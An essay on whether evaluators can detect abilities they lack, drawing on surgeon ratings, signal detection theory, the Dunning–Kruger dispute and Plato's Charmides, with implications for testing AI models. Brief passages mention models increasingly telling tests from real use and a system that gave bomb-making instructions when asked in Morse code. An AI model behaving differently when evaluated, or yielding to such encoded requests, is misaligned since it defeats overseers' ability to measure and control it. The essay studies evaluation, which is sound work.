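# Can evaluators detect capabilities they themselves lack?

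## The question and the argument behind it

Employers evaluate applicants, examiners evaluate students, and AI companies evaluate new models before releasing them. Often the evaluators lack the abilities they are judging. Can someone who lacks an ability find out that another has it? And if they misjudge, do they err in one direction more than the other? People already face this problem when they depend on specialists whose work they cannot check, and AI has made it more pressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence for policymakers, found that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, so testers now face systems that may know more than they do.

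A patient choosing a heart surgeon is in the same position. Few patients can tell whether a surgeon has sewn a bypass graft well, and many consult online ratings by other patients, who can't tell either. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) compared these ratings with death rates. Five US states publish every cardiac surgeon's 30-day death rate among bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Of the 614 surgeons listed, 590 had online ratings, which averaged 4.4 out of 5. The ratings had almost no correlation with mortality (−0.06, too small to distinguish from zero). The average was 4.4 both for the quarter of surgeons with the highest death rates and for the quarter with the lowest.

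Ignorance of surgery is only one possible reason for this. The median rating was based on four reviews, and an average of four opinions would be noisy even if experts gave them. Patients may also have been rating waiting times or bedside manner, which they can judge. However, *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews*, an analysis of 201,154 American surgeons, reports that those whose peers had named them a "Top Doctor" also had higher median ratings from patients. That is mildly reassuring, though a pleasant manner could win over both colleagues and patients.

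### Capabilities, tests and the evaluator

An evaluator is any person, team or AI model that judges what another person or system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for the human or AI system that assesses a model's outputs. The broader sense suits this question better because an evaluator's ignorance can undermine an evaluation before there are any outputs to assess.

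A capability is what a system can do under some achievable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one test. For example, a language model may fail a mathematics problem when it has to answer at once, while the same model solves it when it has room to write out intermediate steps. The word "achievable" excludes trivial cases, such as a prompt that already contains the answer. It is less clear whether conditions that are possible but require a lot of resources should count.

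A failed test therefore leaves open whether the system lacks the capability or the conditions were wrong. A passed test is better evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and treats success as conclusive, because a completed task sets a lower bound on what the system can do. This seems right for a task that nobody has solved before, but it is too strong for an exam question whose answer was in the model's training data, since the model may only be repeating that answer.

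The evaluator's own competence matters at four stages. The evaluator first chooses a test, which requires some idea of what the ability would look like. The. second stage, which AI researchers call elicitation, is drawing the ability out by wording the request well, supplying suitable tools and allowing enough time or attempts. The evaluator then scores the answers and finally decides what the result shows, which takes more interpretation for a failure than for a success. Carro and colleagues similarly discuss tasks, prompts, scoring criteria and the analysis of results, but they deliberately impose no fixed order. The order matters for tracing errors, because even perfect scoring cannot detect an ability that the test never measured.

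### Two ways of being a bad judge

An evaluator judging whether an ability is present can either miss one that is there or raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't. A total count of mistakes doesn't show how many were of each kind. Psychologists' standard tool for separating the two is signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list personnel selection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its later uses.

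In this theory, each case leaves the judge with an impression of some strength. Impressions are stronger on average when the ability is present, but the two groups overlap because a good candidate can have a bad day and a poor one can get lucky. The judge says "present" when the impression exceeds a threshold, the amount of evidence the judge demands. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells the two groups apart, regardless of which verdict the judge favours. Lowering the threshold catches more real abilities but also raises more false alarms. Only higher sensitivity, meaning less overlap between the groups, lets the judge catch more real abilities with fewer false alarms.

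The usual measure of sensitivity is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of present abilities that the judge calls present, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent abilities the judge calls present. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell present abilities from absent ones.

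Suppose three judges each see 100 candidates who have an ability and 100 who lack it.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning, even-handed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 16 | 16 |
| Discerning, strict | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 50 | about 2 |
| Undiscerning, even-handed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |

The strict judge tells the candidates apart as well as the discerning, even-handed judge does, but misses three times as many abilities. The undiscerning judge is worse at telling them apart than either, yet misses fewer abilities than the strict judge because the undiscerning judge's errors are split evenly between misses and false alarms. The undiscerning judge is a noisy evaluator, while the strict judge systematically misses abilities. The strict judge could fix most of the problem by demanding less evidence, but doing the same would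 only lead the undiscerning judge to trade misses for false alarms.

People sometimes confuse the ability to detect a fault with the threshold for reporting one. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The inspectors can usually see the faults as well as before, but their threshold has moved, so remedies aimed at failing eyesight or attention would not help. Radiologists were once puzzled that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and differing thresholds turned out to be part of the reason.

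The formula gives a pure measure of sensitivity only if both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. Judges have to give graded ratings to test this, because yes-or-no verdicts are not enough. Computing either rate also requires an independent source of the truth, such as the death rates in the surgeon study. Testers of a new AI model seldom have a list of what it can really do, so they can more often use the theory to distinguish two kinds of error than to calculate results.

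### The argument, premise by premise

The case for thinking that evaluators miss what they cannot do themselves runs as follows.

1. Judging a performance draws on the knowledge needed to produce it.
2. The evaluator lacks that knowledge.
3. So the evaluator discriminates poorly between ability and its absence.
4. The resulting errors lean towards "absent".
5. So evaluators systematically miss abilities outside their own competence.

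The claim that judging draws on the knowledge needed to perform is most appealing for skills like logic. Someone who cannot tell a valid argument from an invalid one will argue badly and also fail to notice when another person argues well. Psychologists call this the dual-burden account, and it is the best-known explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the pattern in which the lowest scorers on a task overestimate their performance the most. The psychologist David Dunning told Scientific American that non-experts lack the expertise they need to recognize how much they lack.

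The claim looks weaker in other cases. A diner can see that a soufflé has collapsed without being able to bake one, and anyone who can multiply can check a factorisation that took a computer a week to find. Similarly, a patient with no surgical training can compare surgeons' risk-adjusted death rates. The states calculate these by dividing a surgeon's observed death rate by the rate predicted from the patients' conditions, then multiplying by the statewide rate. A surgeon who loses 3% of patients where the prediction was 4%, in a state with a rate of 2%, gets an adjusted rate of 1.5%. Making the predictions requires medical knowledge about who tends to die after an operation, which is different from knowing how to operate. AI tests can often be scored without the ability being tested, too. Carro and colleagues point out that a test needs someone to judge the outputs only when no formula defines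 success and nobody has labelled the right answers in advance.

Whether the evaluator lacks the relevant knowledge varies from case to case. A testing team can hire a virologist, but not someone with an ability that no human has. In most cases, the team probably knows part of the field, and the argument applies only to the part it doesn't know. The team may not know where its knowledge ends, which is one of the difficulties Dunning raises in the abstract of a talk on what he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator".

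If evaluators have nothing else to go on, the first two premises imply that they will discriminate poorly. But they often have other evidence. A manager who cannot program can still see whether the program runs, and a layman has good reason to be impressed by repeated success at something hard to fake.

The step from low sensitivity to errors that lean towards "absent" needs the most support, because low sensitivity alone does not determine which way errors lean. The undiscerning judge in the table has as many false alarms as misses. There is still a decent argument that errors lean towards "absent" at the first two stages. A test that nobody thought of cannot produce a pass, and a clumsy prompt is far more likely to hide an ability than to create the appearance of one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI system that consistently gave bomb-making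 instructions when users asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. The example concerns the system's safeguards as much as its capabilities, and testers needed no rare skill to send Morse code, only the idea of trying it.

Scoring errors can go in either direction. A grader who is out of their depth may reject a correct answer because it looks strange, or accept a wrong one because it reads well. Dunning expects graders to miss ability, since he holds that people often fail to recognise high competence or genius in those around them, but his abstract gives no data for this. The surgeon ratings may be weak evidence, but they suggest that people overrate instead. Nearly four in five surgeons averaged 4 stars or better, and those with high mortality were not rated lower.

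Evaluations of AI also produce false alarms, in which a system is judged to have a capability it lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. An evaluator who takes a high exam score as proof that a model can do the job makes this error. The report also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could cause evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities. So whether evaluators lean towards false alarms or misses may depend on the capability, and even on the claim being tested, since "can answer questions about chemistry" and "can do a chemist's work" need different evidence.

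At the last stage, the result depends heavily on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If a judge thinks three in four candidates lack the ability and wants to make as few errors as possible, the judge should say "present" only when the impression is at least three times as likely to come from a candidate with the ability as from one without it. In the signal detection model, this puts the threshold (ln 3)/d' standard deviations above the midpoint between the two groups. With a d' of 2, the threshold is 0.55 standard deviations above the midpoint, and the judge misses about 33% of present abilities. With a d' of 0.5, it is 2.2 above, and the judge misses about 97%.

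Both judges hold the same belief and follow the same rule, but the second has weaker evidence and so reasonably relies more on the belief. If that judge instead expected three candidates in four to have the ability, the same weak evidence would lead to false alarms for about 97 of every 100 candidates who lack it. In this model, ignorance strengthens a judge's existing leaning but does not create one. The model also assumes that the judge knows how weak the evidence is. A judge who overrates the evidence will keep the threshold nearer the middle and make many false alarms and many misses.

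The threshold also depends on how harmful each type of error would be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

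## The Dunning–Kruger effect and the dispute over it

The dual-burden account began as an explanation of how people misjudge themselves. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave tests to undergraduates at Cornell University and asked them how well they had done. The students with the lowest scores overestimated themselves the most. Other researchers have since found the same pattern many times, and most critics accept that it exists but dispute its cause. If unskilled people overrate themselves because they cannot recognise good work, an evaluator who lacks a skill may also have trouble judging other people's work, but if the pattern is mostly a statistical artefact, it has little bearing on evaluators.

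### The 1999 studies

In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of seven professional comedians. (They dropped an eighth comedian, whose ratings bore no relation to the others'.) The quarter of students who agreed least with the comedians ranked on average at the 12th percentile, meaning that they did better than about 12% of the group, but they placed themselves at the 58th.

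People can reasonably disagree about jokes, so the other three studies used tests with right answers. One tested logical reasoning, one tested grammar, and the last used the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. A student might see four cards showing A, 7, B and 4, and be told that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule holds. The right choice is the A and the 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 7 could break it, though the 7 is a tempting choice.

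| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: actual percentile | Lowest quarter: their estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Wason tasks | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. In logical reasoning, the lowest quarter thought they had 14.2 right out of 20 when they had 9.6. On the Wason tasks, they thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10 but had solved 0.3.

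The dual-burden account explains this in two steps. First, recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. Lacking that knowledge would only make people uncertain. Second, they become overconfident because they give whichever answer seems most reasonable to them, and if they can't see what is wrong with it, they assume it is right.

Kruger and Dunning did not expect the effect in every domain. It should hold for grammar and logic, where knowing the rules more or less amounts to having the skill, but not for golf, where a player can know a great deal about technique and still hit the ball badly. People also need some idea of how to answer before they can overrate their answer, and most people realise that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) contrasts heart surgery, which almost nobody would volunteer to perform, with managing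 a football team, which many fans believe they could do better than the manager.

In an experiment within the last study, the researchers gave a random half of the students a short lesson on solving Wason tasks, while the other half did an unrelated task. All the students then went back over their own answers and marked each one right or wrong. Among students who had scored in the lowest quarter, those who had the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

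Kruger and Dunning considered this result their best evidence, since a statistical artefact should not shrink when students learn some logic. It shows that people who learn how to solve a Wason task can then see their mistakes on it. It is weaker evidence about why low scorers in general overrate themselves, because the training works like an answer key, which would correct an inflated estimate whatever its cause.

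The Wason task is also unusual in having such an attractive wrong answer. Dunning describes a later analysis of the same data, in which 36 students had answered all ten items in exactly the same way. Of these, 28 got every item right and thought, on average, that they had solved 8.9, while eight got every item wrong and thought they had solved 8.3. Those eight students are probably the clearest case of a dual burden in this literature, because they applied a wrong rule consistently and could not tell from applying it that it was wrong.

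### The same pattern with no difference in insight

If nobody in a class had any idea how they did and everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the lowest quarter, whose true percentile averages 12.5, would overestimate by 52.5 points. The top quarter, who average 87.5, would underestimate by 22.5. These errors closely resemble those of the logic students in the table, who were 50 points too high at the bottom and 18 too low at the top. Yet the low scorers in this imaginary class would have no less insight into how they did than the high scorers.

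This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and argued that regression alone would make the top quarter as inaccurate as the bottom quarter, whereas their bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large. But if everyone makes the same guess, the two errors are equal only when that guess is the 50th percentile. If everyone guesses 72.5, the bottom quarter are off by an average of 60 points and the top quarter by 15, a ratio of four to one. The unequal errors therefore require only that people tend to rate themselves above average, which they do very reliably. In one survey, 94% of college professors said that their work was better than average.

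Krueger and Mueller (2002) combined regression with this general optimism to explain the effect. According to the summary of their argument in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), they attributed part of the effect to luck in the test itself. Suppose two students would each normally get 12 out of 20, and both estimate 12. One has bad luck with the questions and gets 9, while the other has good luck and gets 15. The first counts as a low scorer who overestimates by 3 and the second as a high scorer who underestimates by 3, although they judge their own ability equally well.

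Dunning, Kruger and their colleagues gave their side's fullest answer in the 2008 paper. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results in a course exam, then used a second exam five weeks later to measure how much luck had affected the first. The students' ranks on the two exams correlated at 0.52. The standard correction divides the slope of the line relating estimates to results by this figure.

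The lowest quarter ranked at the 15th percentile and guessed the 61st, while the top quarter ranked at the 87th and guessed the 73rd. Between the two groups, guesses rose by only 12 points while real ranks rose by 72, a slope of about 0.17. The correction divides this slope by 0.52, which raises it to roughly 0.32, while perfect self-knowledge would give 1. It reduces the lowest quarter's overestimate, about 49 points on the fitted line, by about 5 points. Ehrlinger and colleagues concluded that luck in the test explains little of the overestimation, and they seem to be right about that.

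However, the correction removes noise in the test but not in the guesses. In the imaginary class where everyone says 65, the slope is zero and stays zero when divided, so the correction would leave the whole 52.5 points in place. An effect can therefore remain after the correction even if low scorers have no less insight than high scorers.

Dunning's more general reply is that calling the effect "regression" only relabels it, because someone still has to explain why people's estimates follow their performance so loosely. This is a fair demand, but the dual-burden account is a theory of why unskilled people in particular lack insight. A nearly flat line of estimates against performance suggests that skilled people have trouble estimating their performance too.

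### Hard tasks, raw scores and money

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) developed the objection into the noise-plus-bias account. Everyone's self-estimates contain little information about how they did (the noise), and the estimates drift towards a level that depends on how hard the task feels (the bias). If a task feels so hard that everyone guesses the 35th percentile, the lowest quarter will be only 22.5 points too high on average and the top quarter will be 52.5 too low, so the skilled people will look like the ones without insight. The dual-burden account does not obviously make the same prediction.

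Burson and her colleagues gave people trivia questions and word puzzles designed to seem easy or hard. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues, people's estimates of their performance followed the task's difficulty much more closely than how well they actually did. On the hard versions, the best performers' estimates were the least accurate.

Dunning objects that trivia is a poor test of the theory, because people often know when they don't know the answer, and he had always said that the effect requires some semblance of knowledge. He also points out that Burson's participants rated themselves below average on every task, which is rare in this research. The 1999 tests were not easy. Students correctly answered about half of the Wason tasks and two thirds of the grammar questions, and the low scorers still overrated themselves.

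His other reply concerns the percentile scale. To estimate a percentile, people must guess how everyone else did. If that were the main difficulty, they should estimate their own raw scores much more accurately. But in the psychology exam, the lowest quarter thought they had scored 30.4 out of 40 when they had scored 22.2, while the top quarter thought they had scored 32.9 and had scored 34.8. Ehrlinger and colleagues found something similar at a university debating tournament where nobody learned the results until the preliminary rounds were over. The weakest quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their debates when they had won 22%.

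These results rule out the idea that low scorers are wrong only about other people. They are weaker evidence against the noise-plus-bias account. The best and worst students in the exam were 12.6 marks apart, but their guesses were only 2.5 marks apart. The top quarter may look accurate partly because a guess in the low thirties is close to a top student's actual mark. The best debaters also overestimated themselves, thinking they had won 95% of their debates when they had won 77%.

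Self-ratings varied even less with score in a survey of 2,043 hospital visitors, who took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge out of ten. The lowest quarter got about 35% of the questions right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves close to 7. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) use this result as a warning in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. Subtracting scores from a nearly constant rating produced the familiar pattern in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, even though people weren't comparing themselves with others.

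Ehrlinger and colleagues also tried to establish why low scorers overestimate their percentile. They modelled how people combine an estimate of their own score with an estimate of the average score to arrive at a percentile. If people in the lowest quarter had known their own true score, their overestimate would have fallen from 45 percentile points to 15. Knowing the true average would have made it slightly worse. The error therefore lay mainly in low scorers' estimates of their own scores, but it would also lie there if everyone guessed about the same score for themselves regardless of how well they did.

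Ehrlinger and colleagues tested whether low scorers knew how they had done but did not want to admit it. They offered some students $100 for stating exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had answered correctly, with a smaller prize for coming close. Nobody won the $100, two students won the smaller prize, and the estimates were no more accurate than those of students without the offer. At a shooting competition, they gave gun owners a test on firearm safety and offered some of them $10 for accurate confidence ratings. If anything, the money made the low scorers more overconfident. Telling students that they would have to defend their answers in an interview also made no difference.

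People also seem to act on their inflated estimates. Dunning cites an experiment by Ferraro (2010), who sold students insurance against a poor exam result. One policy sold for 10 exam points and paid 20 to anyone who finished in the bottom half. Another sold for 4 points and paid 8 to anyone who finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Twice as many students bought the second policy, even though the first paid more and covered twice as many people. More than 80% of the second policy's buyers finished in the bottom half and got nothing back.

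This evidence makes simple boasting an unlikely explanation. It does not distinguish the dual-burden account from its statistical rivals, because money cannot give people information they lack, whatever the reason they lack it. It also does not rule out motives altogether. *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015) had people solve visual puns, then varied how much the task seemed to reflect on them personally before asking for their estimates. Low scorers overestimated less when the task seemed to reflect less on them. They had already finished the task, so their skill cannot account for the difference. A wish to think well of oneself may therefore help to raise the common guess.

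### Newer statistical tests

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for two patterns that a real difference in insight would produce and ordinary regression would not. If unskilled people know less about their own level, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend, which the researchers checked with a standard test for unequal spread. The trend should also bend, because estimates would follow ability less closely at the bottom than at the top, and they checked this by fitting a curve. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) report in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less evidence for the effect than the 1999 studies had.

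The scatter test does not seem decisive, because if low scorers all wrongly assume that they did fine, their estimates could be inflated without being scattered. The test for a bend is more informative, and some later analyses of this kind have found real miscalibration among poor performers. McIntosh and colleagues describe this miscalibration as negligible in practice, affecting a small share of extreme cases. Dunning's replies of 2008 and 2011 predate these tests, but his general point about relabelling is weaker against them because they check directly for the difference in insight.

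Magnus and Peresetsky instead explain the effect by the limits of the grading scale. A student who deserves 97 out of 100 has more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for a student who deserves 3. The researchers asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their statistics grade halfway through an exam, with a bonus mark for coming within three marks. Their model treats each prediction as the true grade plus a random error, typically of the same size for everyone, but keeps all predictions between 0 and 100. Errors that would take a prediction outside that range end up back inside it, which raises the average guess of the weakest students and lowers that of the strongest. Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation.

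This surely happens near the ends of a scale, but it probably cannot explain the whole effect. The version of the model that fit the data closely throughout assumed random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 marks, while the actual gaps between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. With a more realistic figure, the model still fit the weaker students but fit the stronger ones, of whom there were few, less closely. The limits of the scale also do little to explain the raw scores from 1999, when the weakest logic students averaged 9.6 out of 20, well above zero, but guessed 14.2.

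### Confidence, one answer at a time

A single overall estimate is a poor measure of people's insight into their own performance, whatever the method of analysis. Someone who always guesses the 65th percentile will seem perceptive if they happen to score there. To separate insight from luck, researchers need many judgements from each person, so they can check whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy.

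*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) collected such judgements in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers gather the data. The 151 participants, mostly students at the University of Edinburgh, solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two candidates filled the gap. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds.

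The participants first solved 48 baseline puzzles, which measured their skill. They then solved 90 test puzzles and rated their confidence after each one, from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end they estimated their overall score and their rank. Using separate puzzles to measure skill kept bad luck on those puzzles from being counted as overestimation. The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared. Skill correlated at −0.57 with overestimation of rank and at −0.43 with overestimation of score.

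The analysis extends the signal detection theory described earlier, in which d' measures how well a judge tells two cases apart. Here the two cases are the right shape and the wrong one. A second measure, meta-d' (also called metacognitive sensitivity), is how well a person's confidence ratings distinguish their own right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers calculate it by assuming that confidence is based on all the information behind the person's answers, then finding the d' that would produce the observed ratings. If meta-d' equals d', the ratings reflect all of that information, and if it is lower, some of the information was lost.

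The ratio meta-d'/d' is metacognitive efficiency. If Anna has a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.6, while Ben has a d' of 1 and a meta-d' of 0.8, then Anna is much better than Ben at knowing which of her answers are right. But both have an efficiency of 0.8, so Ben is no worse at judging his own thinking and just has less information to work with. In a weak form of the dual-burden account, unskilled people are only like Ben. In a stronger and more interesting form, they also make worse use of the information they have, so efficiency should rise with skill.

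The results supported only the weak form. Metacognitive sensitivity rose with performance on the puzzles (correlation 0.66), but efficiency did not (correlation −0.13, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.05). Efficiency is a ratio with d' as its denominator, so errors in measuring d' could lower this correlation and hide a small positive relationship. However, efficiency had almost the same correlation, −0.12, with skill on the separate baseline puzzles.

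Weaker solvers also tended to be less confident. McIntosh and colleagues took each person's average confidence when right and average confidence when wrong, then averaged the two, so that people who were right more often would not seem more confident for that reason alone. This measure had a correlation of 0.30 with performance. The weakest solvers had an average confidence of about 2.3, roughly the same as the best solvers had when they got a puzzle wrong.

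The researchers also used path analysis, which divides a correlation into the parts that run through different intermediate variables. For estimates of rank, the total effect of skill on overestimation was −0.54. The part through performance was −0.69, and the part through the metacognitive measures was +0.15, which slightly weakened the pattern. The results for estimates of raw score were less clear at first. After the researchers dropped the weakest paths, as planned, the two parts were −0.45 and +0.15.

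As the critics point out, the path through performance was bound to be strong because overestimation is the self-estimate minus performance. It is more telling that the metacognitive measures did not contribute to the pattern, though they could have. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the dual-burden account.

For puzzles like these, the researchers have a strong case against the claim that poor metacognition produces the overestimation. It is less clear that the weak solvers were as unconfident as they should have been. People who are close to guessing should rate their confidence at 1, "very uncertain", but the weak solvers averaged 2.3. The researchers answer that even the best solvers gave about 2.3 when they were wrong, so people may avoid the bottom of the scale. That is plausible, but a scale of verbal labels cannot show whether it is true. In the firearm test,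 Ehrlinger and colleagues had asked for confidence as a percentage. The gun owners overestimated the chance that each answer was right by an average of 28 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring quarter were clearly overconfident. But that quarter had only eight people, and the same ten questions both put them there and measured their overconfidence.

The type of task probably matters as well. Someone who fails to find the pattern in a grid of shapes is likely to feel lost, but the eight students with the wrong rule for the Wason task did not. The same is true of schoolchildren who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one, and so get 24 for 33 − 17. McIntosh and colleagues accept that people who follow a mistaken rule can be confidently wrong, but they regard such cases as special, and it is an open question how special they are.

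General knowledge about disease is likely to include misconceptions of this kind. For the Covid study, McIntosh and colleagues recruited 563 British adults in January 2022, matched to the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 537 after exclusions. Participants judged 30 statements true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. The false statements included the claims that antibiotics can kill viruses and that a coin that has landed on tails four times in a row has an 80% chance of landing on heads next.

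People who knew less were again less confident, even after the same adjustment for how often they were right. The correlation between knowledge and confidence was 0.26. On a scale where 2 means "a little confident" and 3 means "mostly confident", the fitted line rose from 2.0 at the lowest knowledge score to 2.7 at the highest. The least knowledgeable people were about as confident when wrong as when right, while the most knowledgeable were noticeably more confident when right.

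In this sample, people who were more sceptical about Covid knew somewhat less and were slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.12 between scepticism and confidence). Commentators, by contrast, have often described people who distrust vaccines as ignorant and sure of themselves. Only 21 of the 537 participants were sceptical on balance, so the finding may not extend to committed opponents of vaccination. The test did not meet the conditions for calculating meta-d', so the study could not measure metacognitive efficiency.

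### Chess players who know their rating

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from tournament chess players, who have good information about their own ability. Each has an Elo rating, a public number that changes with their results and predicts how they will do against other rated players. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. On average, the players claimed that their true ability was 89 points above their rating. By the Elo formula, this amounts to claiming that they would take about 62% of the points in a match against an opponent with the same rating. The low-rated players overestimated the most, while the top-rated players' estimates matched their ratings.

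Some of this could be regression again, since the researchers measured overestimation against the same ratings that made a player "low-rated". But a rating reflects many games, so luck should matter less than in a single exam. Ratings can also lag behind players who are improving, which would make an accurate claim look inflated. The researchers checked a year later, and only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed.

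UCLA Anderson Review calls these results perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning–Kruger effect. They also create a difficulty for the critics. McIntosh and colleagues suspect the pattern will appear in any task where people find it hard to know their score, but it also appears among chess players, who can look up theirs.

The results fit the dual-burden account just as poorly. A weak player may be unable to recognise a good move but can still read a published rating. The players seem to know their official ratings and to believe that they are better than those ratings indicate. Earlier work found similar optimism. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports overconfident predictions by people who had an accurate idea of their relative skill. In *Overconfidence in tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked poker and chess players to forecast their results. Both groups' forecasts were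 biased upwards, although the chess players' forecasts were informed and the poker players' were otherwise random guesses. This optimism may come more from hope or self-regard than from a failure to understand the game. Dunning told the Association for Psychological Science that overconfidence is inevitable and that people have to manage it.

### What both camps accept

The dispute is over whether a lack of skill makes people rate themselves too highly. Both camps accept that low skill leaves people with less information for telling right answers from wrong ones. Dunning lists studies of exam candidates, bridge players, physicists and clinicians in which stronger performers were better at predicting which of their own answers or decisions would turn out right, along with two studies that found no difference. McIntosh and colleagues found the same advantage for stronger performers with their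 puzzles and thought it unsurprising. The knowledge a person needs to find the right answer is usually also needed to be sure of having found it.

This supports the claim that ignorance lowers an evaluator's sensitivity, at least when the evaluator has only the answer to go on. It does not establish whether the errors are mostly false alarms or misses. If judging an answer to be right counts as a detection, an overconfident low scorer is raising false alarms. The weaker puzzle solvers, however, failed to recognise their own successes, which is closer to a miss. All the solvers were about equally unsure after a wrong answer, but only the skilled ones became much more confident after a right one.

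The eight students with the wrong Wason rule would probably make both kinds of error. They confidently accepted their own wrong answers, and the same rule would presumably lead them to reject other people's correct ones. So how much an evaluator knows may matter less than whether the evaluator mistakes a plausible wrong idea for knowledge, because someone who has no idea can at least notice the uncertainty and ask for help.

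Vanity and hope also affect self-ratings, but they should matter less when people judge a stranger. Kruger and Dunning had some of their grammar students mark other students' tests. The markers still had the same gaps in their grammar, but they had much less reason to be generous than when they rated themselves.

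## Judging skill in other people

The idea that only the skilled can recognise skill is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, written in the fourth century BC, in which Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. If he is right, most patients cannot judge a doctor's skill, and many employers cannot judge an applicant's.

### Plato's doctor and the modern replies

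In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which would let its owner find out what other people do and don't know. Socrates asks how such a person would examine a man who claims to be a doctor (170–171). Medicine is knowledge of health and disease, so someone who understands only knowledge in general might see that the man knows something, but not that it is medicine. The examiner has to ask about health and disease, and check whether the man's statements are true and his treatments correct. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can do this, and that the same goes for every other craft.

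The weak point of the *Charmides* argument is its assumption that the examiner can judge a doctor only by his statements and treatments. The examiner can also check whether patients recover, and Plato knew that this mattered. In the *Gorgias*, he has Socrates say that two men who wanted to become public doctors should first ask whether either had ever cured anyone. The *Charmides* argument also doesn't show which mistake a layman will make, since someone who can't tell doctors from pretenders might trust all of them or none.

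In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and the two experts' past records.

Experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for a novice to use because only specialists can check their premises. A novice might still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more, but a practised debater can look just as impressive without knowing more.

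Other experts' opinions carry weight only if those experts might have disagreed. Suppose a guru has a hundred disciples who repeat whatever he says. For each disciple who agrees with him, the novice should multiply the odds that the guru is right by

P(disciple agrees | guru is right) / P(disciple agrees | guru is wrong)

A guru's disciples are certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't change the odds that he is right, however many disciples there are. If an independent expert would agree with him 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, that expert's agreement doubles the odds.

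Credentials have a similar weakness, since the people who award them may share the guru's mistakes. In a real dispute, both sides often have good credentials. Knowing that a drug company pays one of the experts is useful, but less so if both experts have a stake or the whole profession shares a bias. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some claims that only specialists can assess at first become easy to check later. For example, a novice who doesn't know how to predict an eclipse can check a specialist's prediction by looking at the sky on the day. But many claims can never be checked this way, or can be checked only when it is too late to help.

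Of Goldman's sources of evidence, only the experts' arguments require the novice to judge their reasoning, so ignorance is the greatest handicap there. His novice also has an easier task than many evaluators, because choosing between two experts only requires deciding which seems stronger. An evaluator with a single candidate must also decide how much skill is enough.

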